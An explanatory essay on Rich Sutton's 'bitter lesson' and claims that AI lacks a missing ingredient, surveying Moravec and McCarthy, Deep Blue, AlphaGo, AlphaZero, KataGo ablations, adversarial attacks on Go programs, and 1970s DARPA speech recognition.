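# The Bitter Lesson as an Argument Against Waiting for Neglected AI Ingredients

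## The bitter lesson and the claim of a missing ingredient

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed for about fifty years over what separates existing programs from a general intelligence, meaning a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Some hold that current methods will never get there without a missing ingredient, which could be a mechanism, a kind of knowledge or an ability to learn. Others reply that people have said this about many ingredients before, and that programs usually reached the level of ability in question without them once enough computation became cheap. This reply is now called the "bitter lesson", after *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward signal.

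The dispute bears on timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, John McCarthy (2007) gave the classic form of the missing-ingredient claim. He wrote that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive. Others who make the claim estimate that general AI is decades away.

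The ingredient is often an old idea, perhaps modelled on the brain, that mainstream research has neglected. Candidates include local learning rules (each connection in a network adjusts using only the signals that reach it), predictive coding (each layer of a network predicts the activity of the layer below, and only the errors travel upwards), symbolic reasoning (a program manipulates explicit statements according to rules) and continual learning (a system keeps learning during use without losing what it learned earlier). A recent addition is exact learning, which the subtitle of *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) calls "essential for general intelligence". Exact learning requires the right answer on every input, not just on most inputs as in ordinary machine learning.

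### Sutton's essay

Sutton argues that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. A general method applies across domains and keeps improving with more compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. The alternative is to build in what people already know about chess, phonemes, or the edges of objects. Anything designers fix in advance about the problem or the learner is built-in structure, also called an inductive bias or a prior.

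Sutton bases the thesis on four historical observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run, the gains level off, and the approach may even hold back further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning. The lesson is bitter because this approach succeeds over the one researchers preferred.

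Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In chess, deep search on special hardware beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had worked on methods that used human understanding of the game. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs containing knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learn from data displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton briefly concedes that these networks still use convolution and certain invariances, meaning that their designers built them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the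 picture.

Sutton says he picked these cases from among the most prominent, and he does not count cases that went the other way. The essay is good evidence that the pattern has occurred several times in important areas, but much weaker evidence about how often it occurs.

Search means trying many possible moves, plans or answers and keeping the best by some measure. Learning means adjusting a system's internal numbers using data or experience instead of writing its behaviour by hand. Sutton singles them out because both can use more compute without further insight from the designer. A faster machine lets a chess program examine more positions in the same time and a learning program play more games against itself, but it does little to make a hand-written rule about rooks more useful.

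Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that no simple theory of space, objects, other agents or symmetry will capture them, so designers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover such things. This argument counts strongly against some claims of a missing ingredient but hardly at all against others. A hand-built theory of objects is exactly what Sutton warns against. But a local learning rule or a technique for continual learning is itself a way of learning, and if one of them scaled better than today's methods, its success would be an instance of the bitter lesson.

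Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation, generalising Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a chip, to an exponential fall in the price of a calculation. That fall is easy to overlook during the few years of a typical research project. Researchers work as if their compute were constant, and if it were, built-in knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But over a slightly longer period, massively more compute becomes available. A team could in principle both build in knowledge and develop methods that use more compute. Sutton says that in practice time spent on one is time lost to the other, people become attached to their approach, and programs full of human knowledge grow complicated in ways that make it harder for them to use the new compute.

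### What a factor of ten is worth

Suppose a team builds expert knowledge into a program, and the older, general method would need ten times as much compute to match the result. The improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. A tenfold increase in compute takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the general method reaches the same level on the same budget after 3.3 × 2, or about 6.6, years, without any new insight. More generally, a gain of *k* gives a lead of *T* × log₂ *k* years, where *T* is the doubling time in years. Because of the logarithm, a gain of 100 gives only twice the lead of a gain of 10, about 13 years.

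Two years is a reasonable round number for *T*. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) gave a doubling time of two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. In *A Better Lesson*, posted a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that Moore's law was slowing, and that some computer architects saw the doubling time for a single chip moving from one year to twenty. The price-performance of AI chips has not slowed like that so far. *Chip performance per dollar*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a doubling every 1.7 years between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Across that interval, a tenfold gain takes between 4.7 and 7.6 years. The gains were uneven, as performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year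 as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The figures also use specified peak performance, which real workloads may not reach.

Developers don't have to wait for compute prices to fall, since they can also spend more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. (A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve tasks.) At that rate, training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. But training costs have also risen 3.5-fold a year, so this faster pace depends as much on investment as on engineering.

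The example holds only if the general method keeps improving with compute, and it may not. Michael Nielsen, who calls himself a non-expert outsider to the field, cites the physicist Kyle Cranmer on problems in lattice field theory where ordinary deep learning is nearly hopeless unless designers build in the symmetries of the physics. Learning without those symmetries seems to need far more data and compute, and Cranmer wonders whether the difference is exponential. If *k* grows exponentially with the size of the problem, each doubling of compute lets the method solve only a slightly larger problem.

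After 6.6 years, the general method has matched only the hand-built program's starting level. If the hand-built program has gained just as much from the new machines, it is still ahead by a factor of 10. To show that the general method overtakes it, Sutton needs his observation that hand-built approaches reach a plateau. A forecaster of general AI doesn't need that observation, because the forecaster is asking when any system will reach a fixed level, whichever method leads.

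If compute doubles every two years, the lack of an ingredient can delay general AI by thirty years only if that ingredient is worth fifteen doublings, a factor of about 33,000 in compute, or if compute can't substitute for it at all. Many people who claim an ingredient is missing mean the latter, and growth in compute, however large, doesn't refute that claim.

### Moravec and McCarthy

The same dispute took place at Stanford in the 1970s. Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, argued that many current ideas about how to achieve AI left out an "essential ingredient", processing power. He estimated that human vision carries out 10,000 simple operations on million-point images every second, while the PDP-10, a mainframe of the time, would have needed 160 seconds for one such operation, a shortfall by a factor of 1.6 million. He thought that engineers could close a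 gap of about a millionfold within a decade by connecting many processors. He compared the AI research of his day to designing aircraft before anyone had a strong enough engine, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly".

McCarthy's computer directory preserves an unsigned reply dated 29 May 1976, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. Its author saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times the increase Moravec asked for. At one doubling every two years, a billion-fold increase takes sixty years. But the author conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

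McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought the hardware was already good enough. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In 2007 McCarthy still held that the computers of thirty years earlier would have been enough if people had known how to program them. In his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec had granted that this view could seem plausible for reasoning but called it preposterous for sight and hearing, where the raw data alone would overwhelm the machine.

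Both could be right. In his review of the Lighthill report, a 1973 survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, McCarthy predicted that master-level chess would take more than better methods of searching through moves, because programs would need to recognise the patterns behind "chess ideas". By 2007 he acknowledged that programs played at grandmaster level by substituting large amounts of computation for understanding. He took this to show that programmers still did not understand the mechanisms that would let a machine play well *efficiently*. That scientific complaint may be sound, but his prediction about master-level chess was wrong, and people cite that prediction when they argue against waiting.

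Moravec's 1998 paper is even closer to Sutton's view. It describes AI performance as improving as fast as researchers get access to faster machines, with learning replacing hand-coding along the way. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-built feature detectors when ordinary computers ran at about 10 million instructions per second. Once computers passed 100 million, programs appeared that could learn unusual typestyles from examples, and the best later ones learned everything from data.

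His own dates did not hold up especially well, however. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply the necessary computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he was saying twenty years, and by the mid-1980s he expected affordable hardware around 2020 or 2030. The large project never happened. Falling prices helped AI only when somebody bought the machines for it, and the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second for decades.

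### Two readings of the lesson

People draw claims of very different strength from Sutton's essay. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* distinguishes a soft reading from a hard one. The soft reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. The hard reading is that scaling is all you need, where scaling means increasing a system's compute, data or size while keeping the method largely the same. The article expresses doubt that many researchers in language processing are seriously committed to the hard reading.

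The essay gives little support to the hard reading, which would settle the dispute because no ingredient would be missing. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces the slogan to a misinterpretation of the essay and argues that scale is necessary but cannot by itself explain recent progress. Brooks would say that even the soft reading gives computation too much credit. He points out that engineers who stop writing rules put their ingenuity into designing network architectures, training regimes and labelled data sets instead. He has a point about how much human work is involved and how much credit it deserves. But his point does less to support the missing-ingredient claim, because people already know how to work on better networks and data and don't have to wait for a lost idea to begin.

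*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also distinguishes knowledge of a domain from specialisation in it, a distinction consistent with the soft reading. As systems scale, their builders may need to know less about proteins to predict how proteins fold, but a system that works only on proteins still benefits from that focus.

### The argument against waiting

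The argument against putting off general AI until someone finds or revives a missing ingredient needs only the soft reading of the bitter lesson, plus some assumptions that people who make the argument often leave unstated. The full argument is as follows.

1. People have often said that machines could not reach some level of ability without a particular ingredient, usually one that they took from human thought or from the brain.
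2. In most cases where the outcome is known, general methods with more compute reached that level without anyone building the ingredient in.
3. Compute will continue to grow, and general methods will continue to improve with it.
4. People who say today that an ingredient is missing have no better evidence than their predecessors had.
5. Therefore the claim that an ingredient is missing is, by itself, a weak reason to expect general AI to be decades away.

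This is an induction from a track record, so it is only as good as that record. Sutton supplies part of what premise 2 needs, but his history shows which methods lost, which is not quite the same as showing that forecasts failed. The words "building the ingredient in" also matter, because a network may learn to recognise patterns on a board or keep track of objects through training. In that case, the ingredient may have been necessary all along, and the mistake was to think that progress had to wait until a person worked out how to install it.

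Premise 3 is a prediction about economics and the shape of learning curves. Nielsen guesses that compute per dollar may still grow by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, with the pace gradually slowing. A careful opponent should attack premise 4. A proof that a whole class of methods cannot do some task, or a long series of measurements in which extra compute brings no gain, is much better evidence than a sense that thinking must work differently.

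Even if every premise holds, the conclusion only removes one reason to expect a long timeline, without giving any reason to expect a short one. Sutton gives no dates. The closest he comes is saying that the extra compute arrives over a slightly longer period than a typical research project. Nielsen complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years, twenty or a hundred, and suggests that a hybrid of human knowledge and computation may well be the better choice in the meantime.

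Sutton's argument leaves room for new ideas. In his account of speech recognition, cheap computation made the difference once someone had found a way to use it well, and the methods he calls for, which can discover things for themselves, would have to be invented.

Sutton's essay never mentions language models. They fit its pattern awkwardly, because a game program can generate its own data by playing, whereas the text a language model learns from has to come from people. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* concludes that scaling has deepened the dependence on human knowledge. It also quotes Sutton, who years after the essay called it "an interesting question" whether these models are a case of the bitter lesson at all.

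## Chess and Go

Games are a good test of Sutton's argument because the result shows which side was stronger. The winning chess and Go programs are also unusually well documented, so readers can check how much human knowledge each one still contained.

### Searching a game tree

A chess program looks ahead by building a game tree. From the current position, each legal move leads to a new position, each reply leads to another, and so on. The program can rarely follow a sequence of moves to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and scores the position with a formula called an evaluation function. A simple one adds up the program's pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a knight as 3 and a rook as 5, and subtracts the opponent's total.

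Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. After A, the replies lead to scores of +3 and −2 for White. After B, they lead to +1 and 0. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth −2 and B is worth 0. White should therefore play B, even though only A can lead to +3. Programmers call this rule minimax. It allows a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. If the program has already found that B is worth 0, it can reject A as soon as it finds the reply that scores −2, without checking any of Black's other replies.

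The number of legal moves per position limits how far ahead a program can search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives this number as about 35 in chess and 250 in Go, with games lasting about 80 and 150 moves respectively. Searching six moves ahead without pruning (counting each player's turn as a move) means examining 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions in chess and 250⁶, or about 244 trillion, in Go. At 200 million positions a second, this takes about nine seconds in chess and two weeks in Go.

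### Deep Blue

That was the speed of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997. It was a supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips, 16 in each of its 30 nodes. Its designers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, give 200 million positions a second as the average, while Nielsen gives roughly the same figure as the peak. Each chip generated moves, controlled part of the alpha-beta search and evaluated positions in hardware.

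Much of that hardware held chess knowledge. Drawing on an overview paper by three of the designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, Nielsen counts roughly 8,000 features in the evaluation function. For example, a rook is stronger on an open file, a column of the board with no pawns in its way. If the pawn in the way had a chance to capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open file. The designers considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Many other features came from experts' analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost.

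The team had started out closer to Sutton's position. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that they emphasised search speed at first, and that one of his goals for an earlier machine, Deep Thought, was to see what would happen if a chess computer of the previous generation ran about a thousand times faster. By the time of Deep Blue, chip speed was "secondary", according to the Hot Chips slides. The design goals were to include every evaluation term found in chess books, add terms for every known weakness of computer players, and leave room for extra hardware in case new weaknesses turned up.

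Sutton reports that the losing researchers dismissed "brute force" because it was not a general strategy and not how people play. He is right that massive search did much of what they had hoped understanding would do. But Deep Blue used far more of McCarthy's "chess ideas" than the phrase "brute force" suggests, and Nielsen reasonably calls it a hybrid. Kasparov never played a version without the expert features, so we can't tell from the match how much they contributed. The match does show that people could build a program to beat him using chess knowledge already in books, without first finding out how a grandmaster thinks.

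### Go before self-play

Go programmers could not reuse the approach that worked in chess. Go's search tree is much wider, and nobody could write a good evaluation function. All stones are alike, so a program learns little about who is ahead by counting them, and the value of a group depends on whether it will survive a fight that may last dozens of moves. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found heuristics that worked. Sutton says that enormous early efforts went into using human knowledge to avoid search, and that these efforts proved irrelevant or worse.

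The first real advance did not use an evaluation function. In a Monte Carlo rollout, the program quickly plays both sides to the end of the game, choosing moves partly at random, and the rules determine the winner. The average result of many rollouts estimates how good the starting position is. Monte Carlo tree search uses these estimates to grow a game tree, spending more rollouts on moves that have done well while still exploring some moves it has rarely tried. Programs using plain rollouts played at a weak amateur level, and adding tree search and simple move predictors trained on expert games raised them to a strong amateur level. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida, but only with a four-stone head start.

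DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then built AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues first trained a "policy network" to predict human players' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It chose the same move as the human 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. Hand-made input features contributed very little, since a network given only the board and the previous moves still reached 55.7%. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself and was adjusted to favour moves that led to wins, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, a "value network" was trained to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different self-play game. According to course slides from the University of Toronto, the self-play stage took one day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs) and the value network took a week.

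The value network was the evaluation function that Go programmers had lacked, and it was learned instead of written by hand. One pass through it was nearly as accurate as averaging rollouts by the strong self-play network, using 15,000 times less computation. AlphaGo combined both networks with tree search and rollouts. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and its developers noted that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, according to University of Alberta course notes.

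Human examples still helped at this stage. The network that imitated people worked better inside the search than the stronger self-play version, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero no longer trained on human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a training loop that starts from random play and uses a single network to predict both good moves and the winner.

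1. In each position, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. The network suggests which moves to explore and scores the positions that the search reaches, so no rollouts are necessary.
2. The search produces a probability for each move, according to how often it visited that move. The program picks its move from these probabilities.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program stores every position together with the search's probabilities and the final result.
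4. Training adjusts the network so that its own move probabilities come closer to the search's and its predicted result comes closer to the real one.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

Training minimises (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖², where *z* is the actual result, *v* is the predicted result, **π** holds the search's move probabilities, and **p** holds the network's. The last term keeps the network's weights *θ* from growing too large. The loop works because search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. This gives the network a somewhat stronger player to imitate, and once it has caught up, searching with the improved network produces a stronger player again.

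*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied almost the same loop to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate games and 64 newer TPUs to train the network.

| Program | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses | Self-play training |
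|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0–0 | 3 days, 4.9 million games |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | AlphaGo Master | 89–0–11 | 40 days, 29 million games |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish 8 | 28–72–0 | 9 hours, 44 million games |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 90–2–8 | 12 hours, 24 million games |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60–0–40 | 34 hours, 21 million games |

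The match with AlphaGo Master is especially relevant to Sutton's thesis because Master used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games and used hand-made features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A network of identical design trained on human games provided an even more controlled comparison. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

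AlphaGo Zero discovered standard corner sequences on its own and later played previously unknown variations more often. It was slow to learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that human beginners learn early.

AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its network design as well as from self-play. When the team compared network designs on the same data, a residual network (which has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers) added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Merging the two networks into one added around 600 more. People came up with both improvements, as Brooks would point out, but neither contains any knowledge of Go.

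AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had some built-in structure. Both were given the rules, and both used convolutional networks. These networks suit Go better than chess, because Go's rules are the same at every point on the board, while a pawn's options in chess depend on its row. AlphaGo Zero also exploited the symmetry of Go, in which rotating or reflecting the board does not change what a position means. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, because chess lacks it, but still played Go slightly better than AlphaGo Zero.

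The chess result also counts against equating the bitter lesson with brute force. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, with far more computation on each, while Stockfish, an open-source program with a hand-made evaluation function, examined 70 million. The match conditions were not ideal for Stockfish, which had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute per move, but AlphaZero also won a later match of 1,000 games by 155 wins to 6.

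### How much Go knowledge is worth

AlphaZero showed that a program could do without expert knowledge, but not that such knowledge was useless. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) tried to find out how far the compute needed for self-play could be reduced. His program, KataGo, also started from random play without human games. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF had used about 74 GPU-years, roughly fifty times as much.

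Wu then removed one component at a time in shorter runs of about two days and measured how much longer training would take to reach the same strength without it.

| Component | Type | Extra training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full search on some moves, quick search on the rest | General | 1.37× |
| Forced exploration, with the bad tries removed from the training data | General | 1.25× |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | General | 1.60× |
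| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1.30× |
| Predicting the final score and who owns each point | Go-specific | 1.65× |
| Hand-made input features and endgame shortcuts | Go-specific | 1.55× |

The general improvements multiply to about 3.6 and the Go-specific ones to about 2.6, for a combined factor of 9.1. On a logarithmic scale, a little over 40% of this measured gain is specific to Go. The remaining factor of about 5.5 between 9.1 and 50 is not broken down this way. Wu attributes it partly to engineering differences and partly to the short test runs, since several techniques were becoming more useful as training went on.

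The boundary between the two types is blurry. Predicting who owns each point helps because a win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. Wu generalizes from this that a network should also predict the parts that make up its target. Conversely, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that the value of KataGo's search schedule depends on the game, because long Go games and chess positions may require compute to be allocated differently.

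KataGo's hand-made features, which include a detector for the ladders that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn, are the part of the program closest to the knowledge Sutton warns against. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, the factor of 1.55 saved by these features equals about 15 months of hardware progress. Both Go-specific components together equal 2.7 years, and the whole fiftyfold saving equals about 11 years. Expert knowledge of Go was therefore well worth having for anyone with 27 GPUs, but its absence would not have delayed the field for long.

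### Stockfish's network and chess without search

Chess has since moved towards a mixture. In 2017 Silver and colleagues wrote that neural networks inside alpha-beta programs had never competed with faster hand-made evaluation functions. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small network, using a design from computer shogi, that runs fast enough on an ordinary processor. Each move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program updates the affected sums instead of recalculating everything. In 2024 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search, however, with many rules that people had devised and tuned for chess, and it went on to win the main computer championship repeatedly. Learning replaced hand-written knowledge of what makes a position good, as Sutton would expect, but hand-written knowledge of which lines to search has lasted much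 longer.

Search during play may be less necessary than it once seemed. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing its first choice without looking ahead, had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. With search, it reached 5,185. In 2024 a DeepMind team trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to play chess without explicit search. It had 270 million parameters and reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster strength. But its training data still depended on search, because it learned from 10 million games in which Stockfish had searched to score the available moves.

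### Beating superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program did not play Go especially well. Its most effective trick was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and a strong human amateur learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

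More training had not removed the weakness. The later KataGo networks had over 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 29 times as much as Wu's original run. In 2024 members of the same group tested defences, including training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

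The ring attack on KataGo is the best evidence from games for people who think an ingredient is missing. A person who understands what it means for a group to be surrounded can apply the idea to a ring of any shape, and KataGo apparently had not learned it in that form. Self-play produced superhuman strength in ordinary games but not the reliability that advocates of exact learning ask for. Forecasters should therefore be clear about whether a prediction concerns strength or reliability. The prediction that no program would soon beat a top professional was about strength, so the ring attack does not change the fact that it failed in 2016.

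### Twenty years apart

Sutton says Go followed the same pattern as chess, "delayed by a further 20 years". If compute per dollar doubled every two years, it grew about a thousandfold in that time. Without pruning, that increase adds about two more moves of lookahead in chess and barely more than one in Go, so faster machines alone would not have made Deep Blue's method work in Go. Go also required tree search with rollouts, deep networks, and a way to train them through self-play. Someone who said in 1997 that Go needed an ingredient chess programs didn't have would have been right, but wrong to add that people would have to work out the principles of good Go and write them down.

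The learning approach had also failed earlier. NeuroChess, a 1995 program, learned to evaluate chess positions with a neural network that used 175 hand-made input features, and it won 13% of its games against the free program GnuChess. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Someone who accepted the bitter lesson the day Kasparov lost could have predicted that search and learning would eventually succeed at Go, but not how long it would take.

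## Speech recognition and common sense

Unlike chess and Go, speech recognition and everyday reasoning have no short set of rules that defines success. For decades many researchers believed that people would have to write down much of what they know before a machine could do either.

In a 1969 letter quoted in KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, argued that speech recognisers would remain very limited unless they understood what people said roughly as well as a native speaker does. Two years later, DARPA started a five-year programme to build systems that used knowledge of language to interpret speech.

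### The DARPA speech programme

The programme had unusually precise goals. By 1976 a system was to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, using a 1,000-word vocabulary and an artificial grammar, with semantic errors on fewer than 10% of sentences. A semantic error is a misunderstood request, so a misheard word doesn't count as one if the system still looks up the right document.

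Speech is hard to recognize mainly because it is ambiguous at every level. If a program can't distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", it has four candidates for a three-word phrase containing a word from each pair, and each further ambiguity multiplies that number. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe three ways of using knowledge to narrow the choice.

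Their own system, Hearsay-II, came from Carnegie Mellon University. It consisted of separate programs called knowledge sources, each for one task, such as classifying sounds, proposing words or checking grammar. These programs posted guesses, with credibility ratings, in a shared database called the blackboard. A scheduler worked on the most promising guesses first, so the system could use a few confidently recognised words in the middle of a sentence to predict the words on either side.

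HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, had similar components, but a central program called each of them directly. It answered questions about travel planning.

Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, did most of the work in advance. Its developers wrote a grammar, a graph of possible pronunciations for each word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A compiler then took 13 hours to combine these into one network of 15,000 nodes, in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence. To recognise a sentence, Harpy moved through the network one segment of sound at a time, kept every path that scored close to the best one, and dropped the rest. With this method, called beam search, Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

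Erman and colleagues reproduce the official results from September 1976, which include a fourth system from the System Development Corporation (SDC). The branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows next.

| System | Branching factor | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 33 / 46 | 9% / 26% | 85 |
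| HWIM | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the goals. HWIM and the SDC system were tested on much harder grammars, so their scores don't show that their designs were worse. Harpy and Hearsay-II shared a task, but the developers tested Hearsay-II on only 22 or 23 sentences, so its 9% error rate amounts to two mistakes. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, reports a 16% error rate for Hearsay-II on about 100 sentences with the same simple grammar.

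### Did the statistical method win?

Statistical methods based on hidden Markov models did not win, although Sutton credits them with the win. The programme produced a system that used them, Dragon, which James Baker built at Carnegie Mellon and first demonstrated in 1974. According to Reddy, Dragon's sentence error rate averaged 51% over a range of tasks, compared with 69% for Hearsay-II's predecessor, but Dragon was five to ten times slower. Harpy also put all the knowledge into one network, as Dragon had, but dropped the transition probabilities.

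Later accounts make this less clear. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, calls Dragon clearly the best recogniser and Harpy the best of the others in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009). His group attended the DARPA meetings without competing and later hired Baker. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, describe Harpy itself as a hidden Markov system. But Reddy reported at the time that the systems after Dragon did not use the Markov model, and his earlier report is the better evidence.

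Harpy's win still supports part of Sutton's argument. Erman and colleagues credit its accuracy first to search, because an efficient network let it keep doubtful paths under consideration until it had processed more of the sentence. They also credit better rules for word boundaries and more debugging, which was easier because each test took little computation. So Harpy won with expert knowledge and a simple, thorough search, while using the least computation of the four systems.

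### How a hidden Markov model works

A Markov process moves from state to state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. In a hidden Markov model, an observer cannot see the states, only signals that each state produces with certain probabilities. In speech recognition, the states are the sounds a person is making, and the signals are noisy measurements of the recording.

Suppose a recogniser must choose between "see" and "ice". It treats "see" as a consonant S followed by a vowel V, and "ice" as V followed by S, ignoring the difference between the two vowels. The recording has three slices, and software labels each one a hiss or a tone. Each slice of S produces a hiss with probability 0.8 and a tone with probability 0.2. Each slice of V produces a hiss with probability 0.1 and a tone with probability 0.9. After each slice of the first sound, the speaker either continues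 it or moves to the second sound, each with probability 0.5. The second sound lasts until the end of the recording.

The labels are hiss, tone, tone. "See" could have produced them in two ways:

- S, V, V: 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.9) × 0.9 = 0.324
- S, S, V: 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.2) × (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.036

The total for "see" is 0.36. The same calculation for "ice" gives 0.002 for V, S, S and 0.0045 for V, V, S, a total of 0.0065. The sound alone therefore favours "see" by a factor of about 55.

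The recogniser also takes into account which words are likely. It picks the word string *W* that maximises P(*A*|*W*) × P(*W*), where *A* is the sound. P(*A*|*W*) comes from the calculation above, and P(*W*) comes from a model of the language. If the earlier words make "ice" ten times as likely as "see", the recogniser still picks "see", because its product is about 5.5 times larger.

Training estimates these probabilities from many recordings with known words, so nobody has to choose them by hand. It starts with a guess and uses it to calculate how likely each path is for each recording. It then resets every probability to match how often the corresponding step occurs along those paths, and repeats the process. More recordings give better estimates, and more computation makes it possible to use them.

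### From statistics to neural networks

Jelinek's group at IBM developed this approach outside the DARPA programme. Around 1978 the group moved from artificial grammars to real office correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and by 1984 its system ran in nearly real time if the speaker paused between words. A linguist had promised to "just make a little grammar" for P(*W*) but never did. The group used trigrams, which estimate the next word from counts of three-word sequences in a body of text.

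Expert knowledge remained useful for the structure of these systems, even when the probabilities were learned from data. KubeDojo reports that in one of his later talks, Jelinek gave an accuracy of 35% for a system with phonetic pronunciations and probabilities estimated by experts. Learning the probabilities from data raised accuracy to 75%, but only to 43% when ordinary spelling replaced the phonetic pronunciations. The details of the experiment are missing, so the figures are only an illustration, but in them the phonetic pronunciations matter about as much as the learned probabilities.

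Many specialists had doubted that such a simple model could work. Huang, Baker and Reddy recall that linguists knew that no natural language fits a grammar with finitely many states, and that AI experts doubted a Markov process could represent higher-level knowledge such as meaning. The linguists were right, but a recogniser needed only a good enough approximation of language. By the late 1990s, dictation programs had vocabularies so large that users could not tell which rare words were missing. These programs worked without the native speaker's understanding that Pierce had thought necessary.

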